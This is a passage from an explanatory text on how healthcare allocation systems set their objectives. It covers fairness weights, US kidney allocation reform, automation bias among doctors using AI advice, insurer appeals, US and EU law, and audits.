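
The size of the loss depends on how much the groups differ in years gained. If younger patients gained 7 years instead of 12, equal shares would reduce the total years gained by only 7 per cent.

The calculation shows how many life-years would be lost, but not whether the loss is justified. Someone who thinks that everyone has an equal claim to treatment may accept losing 180 life-years in exchange for 30 places. A supporter of fair innings would not want to give up any life-years, because on that view the younger patients should come first anyway.

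### Weights and floors

With equity weights, the system maximises

Σ wᵢ gᵢ xᵢ,

where gᵢ is the years patient i would gain, xᵢ is 1 if the patient gets a place and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight. Williams proposed weights that favour people who would miss a fair innings, but designers can also use them to help older patients. Here a weight below 2 changes nothing, and a weight above 2 gives older patients every place.

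Real patients' gains vary more, so a weight shifts places more gradually. If younger patients' gains were spread evenly between 4 and 20 years and older patients' between 0 and 12, older patients would get about 14 places without a weight and 38 with a weight of 1.5. Weights protect people with a stronger claim without shutting out anyone who would gain a great deal. But the result depends on who applies, so the same weight could give older patients far fewer places the next year.

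A floor gives a firmer guarantee. The system still maximises total years, but under the condition that

Σ xᵢ ≥ 30, adding over older patients only.

Since the objective still counts only years, the system will give older patients exactly 30 places if it can, and will choose those who gain most, so the frailest may still get nothing. A fixed number can also become unfair when the mix of patients changes. If only 40 of the 300 patients were older, 30 places would give them a 75 per cent chance of treatment, compared with 27 per cent for the others. *Beyond Accuracy* recommends building explicit fairness constraints like this one into allocation systems, but its simulation of invented patients did not test any.

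### Welfare functions that favour the worse off

Another approach counts a year for more when it goes to someone who has few. The system maximises

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−ε) / (1−ε),

where uᵢ is the number of years patient i has left and ε sets how strongly the system favours the worse off. At ε = 0 every year counts equally. At ε = 1 the formula breaks down and the logarithm of uᵢ takes its place.

This helps older patients only if they are worse off than younger ones to begin with. If everyone would live one more year without treatment, and treatment would raise that to 13 years for younger patients and 7 for older ones, the younger patients come first whatever ε is. If younger patients could expect 5 years without treatment and older ones 1, with the same gains from treatment, the older patients would come first once ε was above about 0.62.

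Even that depends on measuring uᵢ in years from today. If uᵢ is the length of a patient's whole life, the younger patients are worse off and get every place. So before choosing ε, designers have to decide who counts as worse off, which is again the dispute between supporters of fair innings and their critics. A very high ε is also a problem, because the system will then choose the worst-off patient even when treatment would add only a few days.

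Designers can also apply the formula to the total years gained by each group. Older patients then get 33 places at ε = 0.5, 50 at ε = 1, and about 67 at very high values, where each group gains roughly 400 years. This avoids all-or-nothing results, but it treats each group as though it were one person, so the formula gives the same value whichever older patients get the places.

### Lotteries

The UK's liver score can put one patient ahead of another because of less than a second of predicted survival. A hospital could avoid this by drawing lots among all patients whose scores fall within some margin d of the score needed for a place. This would reduce total predicted survival by at most 2d per place, since a place could go to someone d below that score instead of someone d above it. The lottery would not help the older patients in the example unless d were at least six years. There would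 also still be a sharp cutoff, since someone just below the margin would have no chance of a place.

A lottery open to everyone protects more people but loses more of the benefit. Nikhil Agarwal, Charles Hodgson and Paulo Somaini estimated the loss for American kidneys in a study described in NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved*. MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* reports that recipients gain an average of 9.29 years of life under the actual system and would gain 7.54 if kidneys went to patients at random, a loss of 19 per cent. The loss would be larger compared with a system that maximised life-years, which the American one does not.

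### How the United States revised its kidney rules

The American system could have become such a maximiser. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) matches kidneys from deceased donors to patients, using software that applies fixed rules. Before 2014 those rules relied mainly on waiting time. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System*, published in 2012, explains that many long-lasting kidneys went to people who would not live long, while people with decades ahead of them got kidneys that soon failed and had to be replaced. In 2004 OPTN's board asked for a study of ranking patients by how many years a transplant would add to their lives. The resulting proposal was called life years from transplant, or LYFT.

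Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker at a 2007 public forum in Dallas who was not a doctor or a PhD. He objected that the proposal would punish him for looking after himself, because he would need a kidney later in life. David Robinson, who spent years studying the revision, told this story in a talk at Data & Society. He also showed a simulation in which the proposal tripled the share of transplants going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half.

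Accounts differ on why the proposal failed. Robinson says the committees rejected it because the simulation made its effect on older patients so clear. OPTN blames the proposal's complexity, since a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next and hospitals could not keep everyone's tests up to date. Robinson also says OPTN gave up the idea after the Dallas meeting, but OPTN was still asking for comments on it in September 2008. Grawe's objection probably mattered, but it may have been less decisive than the story suggests.

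In 2011 OPTN suggested giving the best 20 per cent of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival and offering the rest first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. People of different ages would have had about the same chance of getting a kidney as before, but the plan would have changed which kidney they got. Commenters told OPTN that the plan violated the Age Discrimination Act by using age as an arbitrary test. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) attributes this argument to the government. OPTN consulted legal experts and dropped the age bands.

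The compromise took effect on 4 December 2014. It kept the first part, so the 20 per cent of adults with the longest expected survival have priority for the best 20 per cent of kidneys, behind only a few groups such as children and people whose immune systems would reject almost any kidney. Most other kidneys are allocated mainly by waiting time.

Age still matters a great deal, because OPTN estimates survival with a statistical score that uses age, diabetes, earlier transplants and time on dialysis, the treatment in which a machine cleans the blood. For someone aged 25 or over who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the formula is

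score = 0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1).

A lower score means longer expected survival. The formula avoids the fixed age cutoff that drew the legal objection, but each extra decade of age still adds 0.47 to the score. Time on dialysis also raises the score, so a 35-year-old who has been on dialysis for eight years scores about the same as a 45-year-old who has been on it for one. Patients with poor access to care often join the list late, so the score can penalise them for a delay they did not choose.

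Another change in 2014 helped these patients. OPTN began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. Robinson reports that the gap in transplant rates between racial groups narrowed greatly afterwards.

The score correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer only about 69 per cent of the time, and OPTN found that using every available measurement would raise this to 71 per cent. That was a good reason to use the score only to separate the top fifth of patients from the rest, though patients near the cutoff can still be placed on the wrong side of it.

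OPTN expected the new rules to produce 8,380 more life-years a year. That total includes all the time recipients live after a transplant, even years they would have lived without one. The typical gain per transplant over staying on the waiting list was expected to rise by only about three months, from 5.01 to 5.27 years.

The revision was unusually open. Patients, donors and their families must hold at least a quarter of the seats on OPTN's board, and a separate organisation simulates proposals and publishes data on who gets transplants. In *Voices in the Code*, Robinson admires much of the process but also has many criticisms. The rules offered kidneys first within local zones, but participants hardly discussed these zones in ten years. This was a large omission, because waiting times differed between groups of states by a factor of more than two. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who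 needed a lung, sued over the zones, and OPTN replaced the lung zones within days. OPTN (2019) then proposed circles of 250 nautical miles for kidneys.

### The present system and its critics

*Fixing a Mismatch* (Giorgakis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) criticises the 2014 structure, which was still in place at the time. It describes a 27-year-old with diabetes who has had two failed transplants and eight years of dialysis, and a 64-year-old who is waiting for a first transplant and does not yet need dialysis. The full formula, which also includes terms for diabetes and earlier transplants, gives both patients about 1.96. Neither is in the top fifth, so the older patient can come first by having waited longer, although the younger one has many more years of life to lose.

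Giorgakis and colleagues want older patients to get priority for older kidneys and younger patients for younger ones. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, has done something similar since 1999 by matching kidneys from donors aged 65 and over with nearby recipients aged 65 and over. Within five years, the supply of these kidneys doubled and waiting times for the older recipients fell, without worse survival. The proposal is close to the age matching that OPTN dropped for legal reasons, although Giorgakis and colleagues say age should not be the main factor.

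This would disadvantage older patients somewhat. According to VoxEU's *Choice and outcomes in deceased donor kidney assignment*, a typical older recipient of a high-quality kidney lives about two years longer than one who gets a low-quality kidney. But older patients might also get transplants sooner. HCPLive (2026) reports that the United States discards about 20 per cent of kidneys from deceased donors, including more than half of the lowest-quality group, although even very poor kidneys usually seem to offer longer life than dialysis. Using more of them would allow more transplants, so it would be less common for a younger patient to lose out when an older one gains.

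Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, question the 20 per cent cut-off and object that matching by survival neglects quality of life. They also criticise American organ scores for pursuing different goals, since livers go to the patients most likely to die soon and the best kidneys go to those expected to live longest. Dialysis may justify that difference, because it can keep people with failed kidneys alive for years and there is no equivalent for the liver.

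Dale and colleagues also objected to the formula for kidney quality, which rated kidneys from Black donors as riskier. Removing race barely affected the formula's accuracy. OPTN changed the formula on 31 October 2024 (OPTN, 2025). The American Kidney Fund lists race among the variables in the previous version.

### Several objectives side by side

OPTN has been planning a larger change called continuous distribution. OPTN (2022) describes a composite score that would put candidates in order without first sorting them into fixed classes. In simple form, such a score is

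score = w₁ × urgency + w₂ × expected survival + w₃ × waiting time + …,

so the committee has to choose the weights. In January 2025 it was still working on the project and had added the aim of wasting fewer kidneys, according to OPTN (2025).

In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of transplants from more than six hours to about 15 seconds. This let them test thousands of policies, and they built a website to help the committee compare the results and choose.

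A display like this lets people discard any policy that does worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest. In the invented example, they could discard a rule that gave older patients 30 places but produced only 950 life-years, because the floor gives older patients the same number of places and produces 1,020 life-years. But all five rules in the table would remain, because any rule that produces fewer life-years than another also treats more older patients. The display makes it harder to hide a trade-off inside a weight, but people still have to choose. It can also mislead them if it omits a measure. If it had shown results by age and race but not by region, the committee could have compared thousands of policies without noticing the unfair zones.

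### Asking the public for weights

A committee could ask the public to set the weights. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman and colleagues tried this for software that arranges swaps between patients with willing but incompatible donors. They first asked 100 people which facts about patients should count. Eighty named age and ten said it should not count, but the question had used age as an example, which probably raised the first number. Another 289 people then chose between pairs of invented patients, and the researchers turned those choices into weights. Participants chose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in 56 per cent of comparisons, and a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer in 44 per cent.

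The software first found every set of swaps that gave the largest possible number of transplants, then used the weights only to break ties among them, so a patient's low weight could never reduce the number of people treated. In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered, but their order had a large effect on patients whose combination of blood types made a match difficult. This makes tie-breaking a fairly safe use of public opinion, although some patients would still miss out on a kidney because of it.

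Freedman and colleagues recruited people online and did not recommend using their answers in practice. The 100 people who suggested what should count were between 22 and 64 years old, so none was as old as the 70-year-olds in the later questions. The researchers argue that doctors and patients should take part too, but it isn't clear in what proportions. Medical training doesn't help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

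WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, dealt with the distribution of donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and organisations that received the food each built a model of how they thought deliveries should be shared out. For each delivery, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the software combined the rankings by giving more points for higher places. Participants felt that the models represented their views. A hospital using this method would have to decide how many votes patients should have compared with staff, and whether someone should vote on behalf of a person too ill to take part.

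Voting and surveys also record preferences without the reasons for them. Someone choosing between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old on a screen could not have made Grawe's point that some people need a kidney late in life because they looked after themselves. A public forum can bring out such reasons, but the people who attend tend to be well enough to travel and already know about the waiting list. A survey of randomly chosen people can reach some of the others, so there is a good case for using both.

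### A system that is unsure of its objective

All these remedies still give the system a fixed objective, which may be wrong. Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what those preferences are. It would learn about them from what people do, and it would let people stop it, because their decision to stop it would be evidence that it was making a mistake.

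Russell and colleagues set out the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let u be how much better or worse a plan would make things by the standards of the person in charge. If that person always judges u correctly, then

value of asking first = E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E means the average over the possibilities the system considers. The right-hand side is the best the system can do without asking, by either carrying out the plan or dropping it.

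Suppose a system plans to move nurses from frail patients to fit ones. It calculates a 70 per cent chance that the plan is worth +6 to the hospital's managers and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking the managers is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = 1.2 on average. Asking them first is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because they will block the plan if it is bad. The advantage of asking shrinks if the managers make mistakes, and it disappears if they are wrong about 42 per cent of the time or if the system calculates with certainty that the plan is good.

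No one could allocate care this way yet, partly because the argument assumes one person is in charge, while allocation involves many people whose interests conflict. A system that deferred to an insurer might learn that the insurer wanted to deny more claims, and then deny more.

Past behaviour is also a poor guide to what people value. A system trained on a hospital's records might infer that the staff wanted Black patients to have fewer specialist visits, when the real causes included poor transport and discrimination. Building in uncertainty about the objective does not help if the right objective is not among the options. For example, a system whose only uncertainty was whether to count life-years over five years or ten would still not take fairness into account.

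A more modest version would be possible now. A hospital could rank patients under several objectives and let the software decide only when the same patient came first in every ranking. A person would choose between patients A, B and C, who each came first under a different objective. The same would apply to most choices between a younger patient who would gain more years and an older one who was more likely to die soon. A busy transplant service might have to make many of these choices at night, with a few hours before the organ was unusable.

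## Human review, appeal and law

Passing the hardest choices to a person protects patients only if that person can judge the case independently of the software. Human review, appeals and most laws limit how people may use a system's results but don't change its objective. They are mainly useful against errors about individual patients. They are less likely to catch a poor proxy, or a goal that ignores something patients are owed, because each decision looks correct by the system's own standard.

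### What reviewers need and how often they give way

A reviewer needs the reasons for a result, time to check them, authority to change the result, and no penalty for disagreeing. Australian aged-care assessors lack the authority to change results. If STAT's report is accurate, naviHealth's staff risked discipline when patients' stays differed from the forecast. Reviewers can also lack time. In 2023 the news site ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna, using a program that matched tests to diagnoses, had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process covered routine claims for care that patients had already received.

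The best recent evidence on over-reliance comes from experiments on diagnosis. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, a doctor who had been right saw a wrong answer from the AI, and in 31 the doctor kept the right answer. Doctors gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where they saw no support.

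Those numbers are small, and the doctors may already have been less sure on the questions where the sources looked convincing. But they suggest that giving reviewers reasons can lead to worse decisions if the reasons make a wrong result more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a similar study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

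Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had each completed 20 hours of training on AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. No group worked without advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice.

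Warnings can reduce the harm. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, again planted errors in half the cases, this time using ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a rating helps only if the other models do not make the same mistake. Three models trained on the same spending records would probably all rate a patient who had struggled to see a doctor as needing little care.

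How often bad advice does harm in practice also depends on how often the software is wrong:

share of decisions made worse = share of results that are wrong × share of those that mislead the reviewer.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI for reading lung tissue was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Twelve of these errors, about 0.2 per cent of all readings, met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. A less accurate tool can do more harm than good among the decisions it changes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 AI-assisted assessments of tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times and a wrong judgement for correct advice only 29 times. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting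 errors larger.

Reviewers of allocation decisions may do worse than these dermatologists. A diagnosis usually has a right answer, and the dermatologists wrote down their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's. An insurer's reviewer may see the software's result first and never learn whether the patient needed the care.

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some forbid decisions by software alone, while others require officials to keep their discretion or have "meaningful" involvement. He argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, so the policies make flawed tools look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers escape blame for the harm. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes his observation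 that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval.

Dermatologists who had been right resisted wrong advice in about two-thirds of cases, so human oversight can be quite useful. But Green's point about legitimacy can hold even when reviewers catch many errors. UnitedHealthcare defends nH Predict by pointing out that medical directors make the coverage decisions, but patients learn little from this unless someone measures how often those directors disagree with a wrong forecast. A regulator could measure this by adding files with known errors to the reviewers' queue, as the researchers did.

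Human review can correct some errors about individuals, but it does little to correct a poor proxy, because a reviewer who sees one patient at a time cannot see that a whole group ranks too low. At the hospital that used Impact Pro, doctors' choices barely changed the share of Black patients. Reviewers can protect a patient's claim to care that the system's goal leaves out only if they are allowed to depart from that goal.

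### Appeals and the denials nobody contests

An appeal involves the patient, who has a strong reason to find the mistake. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage and cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. The first row of the table comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the second from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), and the third from HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general.

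| Requests for approval | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Standard requests to six of the largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | not published | 67% |
| Admission to skilled nursing, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

The first two rows do not show that insurers became stricter in 2025. The newer figures leave out urgent requests and smaller insurers. KFF also weighted the newer figures by membership, which gives more influence to insurers that receive few requests and deny many of them.

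It is tempting to conclude that about 80 per cent of denials in 2024 were wrong. But patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they probably choose the ones they expect to win. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, r the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed one did not, then

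error rate of all denials = a × r + (1 − a) × u.

For 2024, the estimated share of denials that were wrong is 9.3 per cent + 88.5 per cent × u, where u is the share of uncontested denials that were wrong. The total could be anywhere from 9.3 per cent, if all the uncontested denials were right, to 97.8 per cent, if all were wrong. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends a missing document.

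A random sample avoids this problem. The HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* used one to estimate that 13 per cent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Experts reviewed 250 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. That year, patients appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and won more than eight in ten appeals. If each successful appeal corrected a real mistake, about 8 per cent of the unappealed denials were wrong. Even if patients had appealed none of the wrong denials, the figure would be only 14 per cent.

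So the reversal rate greatly overstated how often insurers were wrong in 2019. Still, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, and if 13 per cent of those met the rules, about 530,000 of the initial denials were wrong. Results may also be worse than average for people who cannot easily appeal, such as a patient with dementia who has no family nearby.

In the inspector general's sample, some insurers made these mistakes by applying their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said the paperwork was insufficient when the patient's records already supported the request.

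The skilled-nursing figures are more worrying, though they have the same limitation. Of every 1,000 requests, insurers denied about 120. Patients appealed about 22 of these denials and won 21, which left about 99 requests denied. naviHealth denied 14 per cent of the requests it handled, compared with 11 per cent when insurers decided themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. Appeals for other facilities succeeded less often. ASHE, a professional society for hospital engineering, reports reversal rates of 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation.

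The rules of an appeal affect how well it works. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid and marketplace plans have no such automatic step, and only 47 per cent of Medicaid appeals and 43 per cent of marketplace appeals succeeded in 2025. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that outside review may lead insurers to check their denials more carefully.

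Many patients do not know that they can appeal. The Los Angeles Times article *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher with bile duct cancer. Her insurer paid for tests of her eligibility for a liver transplant, then refused several times to cover the operation. The insurer agreed to pay after she used a company whose AI helps write appeals, and she had the transplant in May.

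Appeals work better for coverage decisions than for organ rankings. A liver goes to someone else within hours, whereas an insurer can still approve a nursing-home stay late, although the patient may suffer in the meantime. Appeals also usually test whether a decision followed the rules. Sarah Meredith's liver score could have been calculated correctly and still have put her at a disadvantage because of the five-year limit. Like human review, appeals mainly catch errors in individual cases, although a regulator that collected them could look for patterns.

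### American rules on individual circumstances

Since 2024, Medicare has required private insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on "the circumstances of the specific individual", as WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) reports, so they cannot rely on software alone if it ignores those circumstances. Insurers must also follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where these exist. CMS guidance from February 2024 says that insurers may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay, but they cannot end payment based on the prediction alone and must look at the patient's current condition.

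This rule targets the harm that families describe in the lawsuit over nH Predict. If an insurer obeys it, a woman who still cannot walk on day 17 keeps her place. But the skilled-nursing denials in the table date from June 2024, after the rule applied, and insurers still reversed nearly all of those that patients appealed. A doctor's signature does not show whether the doctor examined the patient's circumstances or copied the forecast. According to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High*, since January 2026 insurers have also had to give specific reasons for a denial. This requirement should make copying easier to spot.

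California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software to decide whether care is medically necessary. The tool must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified clinician may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers must also review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect the tools.

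California's law still lets software approve requests by itself, which makes sense if the main danger is a wrongful refusal. Texas bars automated systems from making a denial, in whole or in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial and exercise independent judgement. Maryland bars relying solely on group data, much as California does, and Nebraska does not let AI be the sole basis for a denial.

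State laws leave out many patients. Federal law generally overrides them for Medicare Advantage, and states cannot regulate the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most workers who get insurance through their jobs. All these rules address errors in decisions about individual patients. An insurer can still set a savings target under them, provided that a clinician considers each case.

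### Limits on QALYs and unequal treatment

Another American law, the Affordable Care Act of 2010, restricts the measure itself. It forbids Medicare to use a cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. It places a similar ban on the research institute it created. Medicare also may not use that institute's research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable than extending someone else's.

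These limits address a claim that the goal leaves out, which human review and appeals can rarely do. However, they apply only to Medicare's coverage and payment policies, so they do not stop a private organisation from publishing QALY results or a hospital from using QALYs to rank patients.

A 2024 federal rule fills part of the gap. It carries out Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including most American hospitals. Under the rule, these organisations may not use a measure that places less value on extending a person's life because of a disability, if doing so denies disabled people care or gives them an unequal chance of it. The civil rights office had already pressed Alabama to drop its disability exclusions, but the new rule also covers exclusions that result from a calculation.

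Of the three patients who needed one treatment place, Patient C, who was disabled, fell behind Patient A only because of a quality weight of 0.5. An American hospital that used this weight would probably break the rule. The rule does not help Patient B, aged 78, because it does not cover having fewer years left to gain. American law on age discrimination is also weaker, since it allows some distinctions by age when a programme needs them to meet its objectives.

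Texas and other states challenged the Section 504 rule in court in 2024, mainly over gender dysphoria and care outside institutions. The rule's provision on measures that discount the value of life still appears to be in force in 2026.

A second 2024 rule, under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, bans hospitals and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, so a hospital would have to examine a SOFA-based triage policy that also counted age.

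Impact Pro did not use race as an input, so searching for sensitive inputs would not have found its fault. The general ban also applies to such a tool, but someone has to notice the unequal results first. The rule can therefore help with poor proxies only if hospitals test outcomes as well as check inputs. Courts have ruled against the parts of the rule on gender identity, but the provision on decision tools appears to have survived.

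### The European Union's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, high-risk uses of AI include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, and systems that triage emergency patients. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard a result or stop the system, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of automation bias.

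Hospitals and agencies that use such a system will also have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Public bodies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The EU has deferred these duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

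The duties on data and risk could expose a poor proxy before it affects anyone. Oversight and explanation mainly help with individual errors, and oversight has the weaknesses that Green describes. An assessment of fundamental rights might reveal that a goal ignores older or disabled people, but the Act has no rule on which patients a health service should put first.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes rules written entirely by people. It would probably not cover a formula like the one that cut home care in Arkansas, although that formula did far more documented harm than any language model has done in allocation. It is less clear whether the definition covers simple statistical scores, which are fitted to data but involve little of what people usually call AI. The American rule on decision tools avoids this difficulty by covering all of these tools.

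Older European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machines. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a health score that a clinician almost always follows.

### Audits, publication and the power to suspend

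An audit covers many patients, so it can reveal a poor proxy that no individual case would. Before using a system, a hospital can run it on past records and compare selection rates by age and disability. The hospital also needs a separate measure of need, because a difference in rates might reflect a real difference in need. Once the system is in use, the hospital has to repeat the comparison with actual outcomes.

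HHS OIG's work on skilled nursing shows the value of detailed records. Insurers refused nursing-home residents far more often than other patients, but the insurers' overall denial rates did not show this. HHS OIG recommended that CMS collect data on each request, including the type of service and any contractor involved, and find out why insurers refused residents so much more often.

An audit also has to include enough people from each group. If 13 per cent of denials are wrong, a simple random sample of 250 measures that rate to within about four percentage points either way. If only 25 of those denials involve disabled patients, the margin for that group is about 13 points, which is too wide to be of much use. Measuring the rate to within five points takes about 175 denials per group. Hospitals often record disability inconsistently, so auditors may have to ask patients.

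Publishing results lets outsiders check them, but a badly chosen figure can mislead. KFF reports that in 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8 per cent of requests and Elevance, another large insurer, denied 4.2 per cent. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members. The federal rule that made insurers publish their rates from March 2026 does not require them to publish the number of requests or to break the rates down by type of care.

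More detailed data can lead states to act. In 2025 Massachusetts made insurers report approvals and denials by type of service, according to KFF. The state then banned prior authorisation for many services, including some that insurers had nearly always approved, such as physical therapy and scans for cancer patients.

A health service can also publish the objective, the weights and the time horizon. This is the best safeguard against a goal that leaves out someone's claim, because people cannot object to a choice they do not know about. Publishing the formula may not be enough, because the fault in how the UK's liver score handled cancer was not visible from its weights. An online calculator lets patients and doctors change one fact at a time and compare the scores.

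Suppliers may object that publication reveals trade secrets or helps people game the system. Gaming is a real risk when a score depends on what applicants say about themselves, as in Los Angeles's homelessness services. The gaming objection is weaker for a score that uses blood tests, and it does not justify hiding what the system maximises.

An audit helps patients only if someone can act on it. Agreed changes to the UK's liver scheme were delayed for more than five years. A named person with the power to suspend a system could shorten such delays, whichever kind of failure the audit found. Deciding in advance what should trigger a suspension would also help. In the earlier example of 100 frail patients, the model predicted that 25 would survive. If that forecast were right, there would be only about a one-in-50 chance that 16 or fewer would survive. If the true survival rate had fallen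 to 10 per cent, the number would almost always be that low, so 16 or fewer survivors would be a reasonable trigger. The person in charge would also need a fallback for deciding whom to treat while the system was off.
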